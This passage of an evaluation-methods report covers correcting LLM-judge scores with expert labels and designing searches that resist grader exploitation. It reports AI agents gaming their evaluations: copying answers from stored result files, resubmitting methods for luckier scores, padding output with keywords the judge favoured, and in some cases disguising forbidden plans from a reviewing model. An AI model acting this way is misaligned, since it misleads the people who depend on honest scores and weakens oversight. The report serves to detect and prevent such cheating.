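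Advice on such small samples conflicts. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) suggests the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for small evaluations because they were often inaccurate in simulations. Arawjo's software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

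More expert labels would help more than a better formula, but they are expensive. Narrowing the interval in the example to ±2 points would take about 710 labels, or about 460 if the judge's scores are also used. At $600 per review, the labels would cost roughly $425,000 without the judge's scores or $275,000 with them.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) report in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the share of labels a judge saves is approximately the square of its correlation with the experts. In the example, the squared correlation is 0.35, so 50 labels plus the judge are equivalent to about 77 labels alone. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2.

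Gao, Sicilia and Shi apply the method to comparisons between translation systems, and a search can use it to compare two configurations. Both configurations attempt the same tasks, and the evaluator corrects the difference in their scores instead of each score separately. If the judge overrates both by the same amount, the errors cancel. The number of expert labels saved depends on how well the judge predicts which configuration the experts will prefer on each task, and by how much.

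### Which runs to label

The correction works only if the labelled runs are representative. In an adaptive search, the runs depend on one another because earlier scores determine each new configuration. The evaluator can still get a representative sample by waiting until the search has finished and then choosing at random from all the runs. The corrected estimate describes that full set, including runs from early configurations that hardly worked. To estimate how often the winning configuration succeeds, the evaluator should run it again and label a random sample of the new runs.

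If experts label only the runs that the judge passed, the evaluator learns nothing about successes that the judge missed. The jailbreak researchers labelled only passes because nearly all the responses that their screening judge rejected were harmless, and labelling them would have used up the budget. In the worked example, the experts found no successes among the 40 failed runs they checked. The success rate among all failed runs could still be as high as 7.2%, which would mean about 580 missed successes in the whole collection.

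A compromise is to label a larger share of the passes than of the fails, then weight the labels to compensate. If experts label 40 of the 2,000 passes and 10 of the 8,000 fails, each labelled pass represents 50 runs and each labelled fail represents 800. One true success among those ten fails would add eight percentage points to the estimated success rate. If the experts find none, the estimate will look more precise than it is, because ten runs are too few to show how many successes the judge missed.

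An evaluator may also want to use earlier labels to choose which runs to label next, for example by sending the experts more runs of a promising configuration. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most methods of this kind assume a sampling scheme that doesn't depend on earlier results. Newer versions allow the scheme to depend on them, but the evaluator has to record how likely each run was to receive a label. A simpler solution is to reserve some of the labels for a random sample of runs and use the rest freely.

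### Why labels go out of date

Some evaluators estimate the judge's error rates once and apply them to later results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a standard formula from medical testing:

success rate = (judge's pass rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

In the worked example, the judge passed all four successes and 6 of the 46 failures, so its sensitivity was 100% and its false positive rate was 13%. The formula gives (20% − 13%)/(100% − 13%), which is again 8%.

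Now suppose the search continues and finds a writing style that raises the judge's false positive rate to 30%. The true success rate is still 8%, but the judge passes 35.6% of the new runs. With the old error rates, the formula gives a success rate of 26%. The evaluator would report that the system had become three times as capable when only its writing had changed. Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness if the evaluator reuses an old sample.

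*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades, even without a search. Two judges graded answers to biology questions by two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler measured each judge by its sensitivity minus its false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. One judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, and the other scored 0.53 and 0.18. Correcting the grades with one set of error rates for both models could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

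The same difference is the denominator of the formula, so a mistake in the error rates distorts the result more when the judge is weak. In one of Fiedler's simulations, the judge scored 0.3 on one model and up to 0.6 on the other. At the largest gap, correcting with the same error rates for both models gave a worse comparison than not correcting.

A search tends to keep the configurations that the judge overrates, so the evaluator can't assume that error rates will stay the same, even though two configurations of one model may be more alike than two different models. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing results with partial human checks, likewise assumes a stable grader and a representative sample. The safest course is to label a new random sample at each major stage of the search. In the example above, a fresh sample of 50 would have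 contained about 18 judge passes and four real successes, making the change in the judge's error rates easy to see.

### The most that a judge can save

A better correction formula can't get around a weak judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if a judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts and ρ is its correlation with the true verdicts, an unbiased estimate can make n random labels worth at most

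n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many runs the judge scores. They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model under test succeeds. In that case the judge can at best double the value of the labels. A model that gets 90% of answers right, for example, needs a judge that is right more than 90% of the time to beat this limit.

Dangerous tasks usually have the opposite pattern, with few successes and many failures. The proof still applies with success and failure swapped, so the limit of two holds for any judge that makes at least as many errors as there are true successes. The judge in the worked example meets this condition, with six errors and four true successes in 50 runs. So does the grader in the opening case, which has a false positive rate of 5% and made 505 errors on a collection with 100 successes. Its squared correlation with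 the truth is only 0.13, so 50 random labels combined with its scores are worth about 57 labels alone. That grader is still very useful for deciding which runs to review, but it adds little to an estimate of how many succeeded.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. The possible gain stayed below a factor of two, except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges that gave probabilities instead of plain verdicts allowed somewhat larger gains, but still less than a factor of two for the strongest models.

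The limit is less strict when checking a task is much easier than doing it. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the maximum gain is a factor of four. The proof also assumes that the evaluator chooses runs to label uniformly at random. For the grader with 505 errors, taking about 40% of the labels from runs it passed and 60% from runs it failed could in principle make each label as informative as nearly four labels chosen at random. But with 50 labels, the 30 reviews of runs it failed would have only about a 3% chance of including any of the ten missed successes, so the evaluator couldn't get that gain. In tests by Dorner and colleagues, adding a judge to this kind of divided sampling rarely improved it by more than a factor of two.

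A judge's scores need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with experts. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4, which answered 84% of MMLU questions correctly, to grade Claude Sonnet and several hypothetical models made by correcting some of Claude's mistakes. GPT-4 ranked the better models below the worse ones. A judge that grades by its own answers penalizes a model for correctly answering any question the judge got wrong. A search guided by such a judge would drop the configurations that outperform it, which are the ones an evaluator of dangerous capabilities most needs to find.

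In simulated comparisons, Arawjo found that for many common measures of agreement, the risk of declaring a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because an accurate judge has little random error, so even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant.

### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

When labels are scarce, estimates of the judge's error rates can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* describes a way to keep the estimates of sensitivity and false positive rate within bounds calculated from the labelled runs. The method estimates these two rates together with the success rate, choosing the values that make all the observed verdicts most probable.

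The bounds are 75% intervals. In the worked example, where the judge passed all four successes and six of 46 failures, they would limit sensitivity to between 66% and 97%, and the false positive rate to between 9% and 21%. More labels narrow the bounds. Bounds that exclude the true rates bias the estimate, and more labels won't remove this bias if the bounds stay wrong. The researchers accept some bias in exchange for an estimate that varies less from sample to sample.

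They tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a chat model. It lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with earlier methods that also treat all outputs alike. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and set separate bounds for each group lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The largest gains came with the fewest labels. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 9% reduction is like having about 55 labels instead of 50, and a 30% reduction is like having about 71.

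These gains require that the labelled runs and the rest be random samples from the same source, that the judge's error rates be constant within each group, and that the human labels be correct. The method uses bounds on the error rates estimated from the labels, but the mathematical results cover only fixed values for those rates. A search that exploits the judge would produce runs with new kinds of errors, which would break the assumption of constant error rates.

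The analysis also shows that when successes are rare, the judge's false positive rate (how often it passes failed runs) matters more than its sensitivity. If a share θ of runs succeed, a small mistake in the false positive rate biases the estimate (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal mistake in sensitivity. This ratio is 11.5 at a success rate of 8% and 99 at 1%. The evaluator should therefore measure the false positive rate as precisely as possible. A random sample of runs helps with this because it will consist mostly of failures.

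### Using the labels to improve the grader

Besides correcting the grader's scores, the evaluator can try to improve the grader. Quinn and colleagues, for example, studied their judge's mistakes and then rewrote its rubric. Fifty labels are too few to train a reward model, but they may be enough to reveal that a judge gives a passing score to every agent that claims success.

The evaluator can't then reuse the same labels to measure the new grader. Suppose the evaluator keeps revising the rubric until the judge agrees with the experts on all 50 runs. The average difference between judge and experts is zero, so prediction-powered inference makes no correction, even though the judge may still be wrong on many of the other 9,950 runs. Angelopoulos and colleagues rule this out by requiring a grader independent of the labels.

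Developing the grader on 25 labels and measuring its errors on the other 25 leaves few labels for either job. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) uses every label for both. With five groups of ten labels, for example, the evaluator trains a grader on four groups and measures its errors on the fifth, then repeats this until each group has been tested on once. Averaging the five results gives a corrected estimate. In the paper's comparisons, this was consistently more powerful than splitting the labels once, and the intervals varied less. The method suits a trained classifier better than a rubric written by a person, because the person can't forget the runs they have already read.

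### When the experts disagree

All these corrections treat the expert's verdict as the truth. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), which compares prediction-powered inference with another correction method, lists this assumption as a limitation because human labels can be noisy too.

Expert errors matter most when success is rare. Suppose 1% of runs truly succeed, and an expert recognises 90% of successes but wrongly passes 3% of failures. The expert will pass about 3.9% of all runs, nearly four times the true success rate. More labels from the same expert would make the evaluator more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

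The evaluator can reduce mistaken passes by having two more experts read each run that the first expert passed, and counting it as a pass only if at least one of them agrees. This lowers the pass rate to 1.1% and would usually require only about four extra reviews in a sample of 50. The 1.1% figure assumes that the experts make their mistakes independently, so they shouldn't see one another's verdicts. Rechecking the passes won't catch successes that the first expert missed, so the evaluator should also have someone recheck a few of the fails.

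Reporting the disagreement shows readers how much the estimate depends on the choice of expert. Suppose one expert passes four of the 50 runs and another passes five, with three runs in common. They agree on 94% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.63, but the success rate is 6% if both have to pass a run and 12% if one is enough. The evaluator can calculate the corrected estimate under each rule and report both results with their intervals.

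Collecting more opinions won't settle a disagreement about definitions, like the one between the security firms and the curl maintainers. Averaging the two sides' verdicts would produce a number that fits neither definition, so the evaluator has to choose a definition before collecting the labels.

A reported gold label may not come from an expert. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a set of 54 code-quality cases, of which experts scored only 15. The researchers calibrated a model against those experts and used it to label the other 39, so for most of the set, a judge's agreement with the "ground truth" was agreement with another model. The researchers disclose this and call it a real weakness. All their agents and judges also came from a single model family, so they may share blind spots.

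The original experts may be hard to reach later. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions that relied on expert graders, notes that a different group would have given different scores, and that adding newer models becomes harder as the organisation loses access to the original participants. An evaluator who expects to continue a search next year can keep a set of labelled runs with the experts' written reasons. New experts can then grade some of those runs before grading new ones, which shows whether a change in the success rate comes from the system or the graders.

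## Search designs that limit exploitation of the grader

Expert labels can correct a score after a search, but an evaluator can also design the search to make the grader's errors harder to exploit. Most evidence on how to do this comes from searches for better prompts or training methods, not from tests of dangerous capabilities. Those searches also kept whatever an automatic grader scored highly, so they failed in similar ways.

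*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report that Vansh Wahi published in September 2026, covers months of such searches on contracts, legal compliance and code quality. In one, a language model judge rated directories of code from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the scoring program filled in a 3 for every quality it couldn't find. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the search picked the version with no rubric.

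Rating everything 3 can beat the original judge if that judge's ratings are too high. Suppose people rate four directories 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the judge rates each one a point too high. The judge's average error is 1, but rating every directory 3 gives an average error of 0.5. The scoring program should have counted a reply without ratings as a failure. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the mistake, although a table in the same paper lists it among the automatic rejections.

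In another case, agents reviewing contracts passed all 47 test cases by copying the expected answers from result files they had found from earlier runs. Without those files or their file tools, they passed 32 cases (68.1%). On five other sets of cases, agents also scored 100% when they could read the answers, but between 35.3% and 88.9% when they could not.

### Five safeguards and the failures they answer

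Wahi responded by dividing the work. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts an edit to the prompt, and a third reviews the edit, but only a coordinating agent can run tests or apply it. The full system has five safeguards.

| Safeguard | Failure it answers | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| An isolated workspace | Agents copied stored answers | Errors in the judge or the labels |
| Separate roles with limited information | An optimizer approved its own edits because they pleased the judge | An optimizer that learns over several retries what the reviewing model accepts |
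| Fixed checks on every edit | An edit removed the rubric or changed the output format | Anything the checks don't list |
| Cases held back from the search | A prompt worked mainly on the cases used to develop it | Judge errors that also affect the held-back cases |
| A planted case that no honest agent can pass | Agents got the answers by some unknown route | An agent that cheats on only some cases |

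None of the five designs checks whether the reference labels are correct. In one case, a software error had labelled an agreement as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. When an agent correctly reported the omission, the judge marked the agent wrong, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. Some judge errors also have no mechanical remedy. For example, a judge failed an agent for not mentioning a stray semicolon, even though the agent had reported an illegal three-year contract term.

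Revising the judge's instructions didn't help much. Four rounds of changes to the code judge's rubric and checking steps did not increase its exact agreement with the reference ratings. Making the judge give its reasons before its score raised agreement from 23 to 28 of 54 directories, but the original version had reached 25. RAND, a research organisation, also found that automatically optimized grading prompts often added noise or overfitted to artificial validation data. In its tests, a single rubric did better than splitting the criteria, which conflicts with the more favourable results described earlier.

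Wahi's evidence is limited. Besides the mostly model-made code labels and the single model family mentioned earlier, the paper has only one author, most sets had fewer than 20 cases, and each result comes from a single run. The paper compares results with and without a safeguard only for the isolated workspace, so it shows what went wrong more clearly than how much each safeguard helps.

### A second grader that the search never sees

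Held-back cases don't protect against a search exploiting a judge's preferences if the same judge grades them. In one of Wahi's searches, the optimizer found keywords that the judge rewarded and put them into a standard opening for every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agents were no better at finding defects. The keywords would probably have raised the same judge's pass rate on new cases. The paper's best held-back result has this weakness and is also small. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used in the search and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-back cases, a net gain of only two held-back cases.

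A different grader, whose scores the search never sees, can reveal such a preference if it doesn't share it. Suppose two judges each wrongly pass a share f of failures, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Of the failures that the first judge passes, the second will also pass a share of

f + ρ(1 − f).

In the opening example, the grader passed 90 real successes and 495 failures, for a precision of 15%. If a hidden judge with the same error rates checks those passes and accepts 90% of the real successes, the gain in precision depends on how correlated the two judges' errors on failures are. If the errors are independent, about 25 false passes remain and precision rises to 77%. With a correlation of 0.21, the average among the ten judges mentioned earlier, about 124 remain and precision rises to only 40%.

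A search can make the overlap between the judges' errors worse. If both judges overrate confident writing, a search that learns to score well with the visible judge will also score well with the hidden one. The judges in the jailbreak audit shared many errors, so a second language model may add little there. A hidden software test or laboratory measurement is more likely to make different errors. The evaluator can save money by using the hidden grader only on finalists, but shouldn't discard every run that grader rejects, because in the example it would reject nine of the real successes.

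In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 as automated alignment researchers. The agents looked for ways to train ten problems, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks, out of small open models. For each problem, they optimized the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions, and they weren't told which additional benchmark the researchers had held back.

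The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-back benchmark for all ten problems. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the ones they chose. The gains from those methods persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also tested the methods with Petri, a tool in which one model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in the Petri test for almost every problem and conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles, so this test was independent of the benchmarks but relied on one model's judgement.

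Chen and colleagues also had the agents optimize only one benchmark, a test of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions are meant to take over a model. The winner closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, which were hidden from the agents, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on the second. The hidden benchmarks exposed this failure, but to prevent it, the search needs several varied graders from the start.

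### Fixed rules that overrule the judge

In Wahi's system, the reviewing model can't override a fixed check that rejects an edit. An edit can normally add at most one example and change at most two instructions. It must not contain instructions for the agent to read files or run commands, and it must not change the output format.

Such checks use very little compute. In a round on 100 cases, the three models that diagnosed, drafted and reviewed the edit used about 15,000 tokens, while running the test cases used about 45 million. Over roughly 50 rounds, the automatic safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six were edits that the reviewing model had approved but that lowered the pass rate when tested, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The safeguards rejected two others for containing too many examples, although the optimizer's instructions allowed up to three. Inconsistent rules can therefore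 block legitimate work.

A search may also settle on a result that barely stays within a fixed limit. In one week-long run by Chen and colleagues, the agents could make a model look much safer by having it refuse more harmless requests. A rule excluded any version that refused significantly more than the original. The highest-scoring version, with 48.0 points, broke this rule, and the winner, with 21.6, only just satisfied it. In the main experiments, another rule excluded methods that damaged general ability, but it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten reported cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Reporting only that the winner passed every rule would hide these losses.

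In a test for dangerous capabilities, a rule can also reject an unexpected method that works, so the evaluator should keep the rejected runs and have someone read a sample of them.

### Planted cases that no honest run can pass

In one of the contract cases, the expected answer was mistakenly that a full stop in a standard opening clause is a fatal violation, which no competent reviewer would say. Agents that passed all 47 cases must therefore have seen the answers. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and audits any perfect score.

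In a cyber test, the evaluator could add a task whose flag exists only in the answer file, not on the target machine. An agent that submits the flag must have accessed the answer file somehow.

One planted case costs very little and catches an agent that copies every answer. If an agent copies a random share c of its answers, m planted cases catch it with probability

1 − (1 − c)^m.

If an agent copies 10% of its answers, one planted case has a 10% chance of catching it, and it takes 29 cases to reach a 95% chance. An agent that recognises the planted cases could also fail them on purpose. Planted cases can't expose the keyword trick, because the agent that used it didn't copy any answers.

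### Isolating the grader from the agent

Isolation prevents copying, but it can make an agent look weaker. In the contract test, agents scored 68.1% after losing both the stored answers and their file tools, so some of the drop from 100% may reflect the missing tools. In one of Wahi's tests without tools, four cases timed out because the prompt still told the agent to open a reference file. All four passed after the prompt told the agent more clearly not to open it.

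The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), faces the same trade-off in its tests of AI agents. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI is moving its coding tests entirely offline but lets agents in its cyber tests install software and visit approved websites. CAISI also suggests removing files that reveal solutions, preventing agents from editing anything used for scoring, and adding checks that agents don't know about.

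Chen and colleagues stored the held-out data under a separate user account so that only the evaluation program could read it. The agents submitted a trained model and received summary scores. This stops agents from copying the test questions, but a search can still use summary scores to find what a judge rates highly.

### Fewer candidates and more varied finalists

Limiting the number of candidates makes the search less likely to trigger a rare bug in the grader, but also less likely to find a rare real success, so a strict limit could hide the capability the evaluator is looking for. It may be better to limit how many configurations the search tries between expert checks.

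A limit on reruns has fewer drawbacks. Chen and colleagues found that their agents cheated on 39 of the 1,601 training methods they proposed. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Averaging all runs of a configuration, instead of keeping the best one, removes the benefit of resubmitting. Even without cheating, the winning score was the highest of about 150, which the researchers acknowledge biases it upwards.

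They also used Petri to test methods from different places in the ranking. Scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method tested | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement had come by the middle of the ranking. Four methods per problem are too few to tell whether progress stopped there or became too slow to detect. Still, an evaluator who checks only the top-ranked configuration would miss a much lower-ranked one that works equally well.

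The experts should also see finalists that work in different ways. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach. If the 50 highest-scoring runs in a search all exploit one grader error, the experts could reject all 50 and never see a successful run in 60th place that takes a different approach. The evaluator can group the configurations by how they work, as Rosser and Foerster did with agent programs, and send the experts the best of each group.

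There is little direct evidence that variety helps. In two extra searches, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a model rated as sufficiently novel. The winners' benchmark scores were at least as good as before, and their Petri results were much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. Variety also takes up expert time, because some of the lower-scoring finalists will in fact be worse.

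### Reading the action records

Someone who reads the record of how a run got its score can spot a problem that no rule covers, as the audit of the missing rubric showed. But CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* says reading every record by hand would have been infeasible. CAISI had language models flag suspicious records, which people then checked.

CAISI recommends using several reviewing models and, at first, setting them to flag too much, because people can discard false alarms but can't check what the models missed. The models did better when given the intended solution and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Random spot checks easily miss rare cheating. At the rate Chen and colleagues found (39 in 1,601), a random sample of 50 has a 29% chance of missing every case.

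That rate covers only the cheating their monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the research agents and also confirmed which cases were cheating, so it may have missed tricks that would fool it too. In eight of the 39 cases, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed proposals. Humans should therefore read the winners' records even if no model has flagged them.

Evaluators also have to decide how to treat an unexpected success. In one of CAISI's cyber tests, an agent fails if it brings down the target with a generic attack instead of by exploiting the specified vulnerability. An evaluator looking for the worst an agent can do should also record that the target went down.

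### Official guidance and what to disclose

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as preliminary, voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has also started testing some models on data they can't have seen in advance.

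*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. It advises evaluators to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample, check the grader for bias, and use the same grader and rubric for every model. If they optimize the test set-up, it advises them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect. The document doesn't cover agent evaluations or assessments that need domain experts, which leaves out much of the testing for dangerous capabilities. CAISI's advice on cheating, which does cover agents, encourages evaluators to publish action records, or at least a representative part of them, and to describe their set-up and review methods if they can't.

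A report on an adaptive search should disclose:

- how many configurations and runs the search tried, including reruns and those it dropped
- the grader's model, instructions and rubric, any changes during the search, and how it scored missing or unreadable output
- what the agent and the search could see, including scores, files and the internet
- the grader's error rates on a fresh sample of the search's own output, and who labelled it
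- which tests the search never used, and whether anyone used them to choose a winner
- how many runs the fixed rules rejected, how close the winner came to each limit, and the results of any planted cases
- how the evaluator chose the finalists, how many records people read, and how the result changes if runs with cheating count as failures or successes
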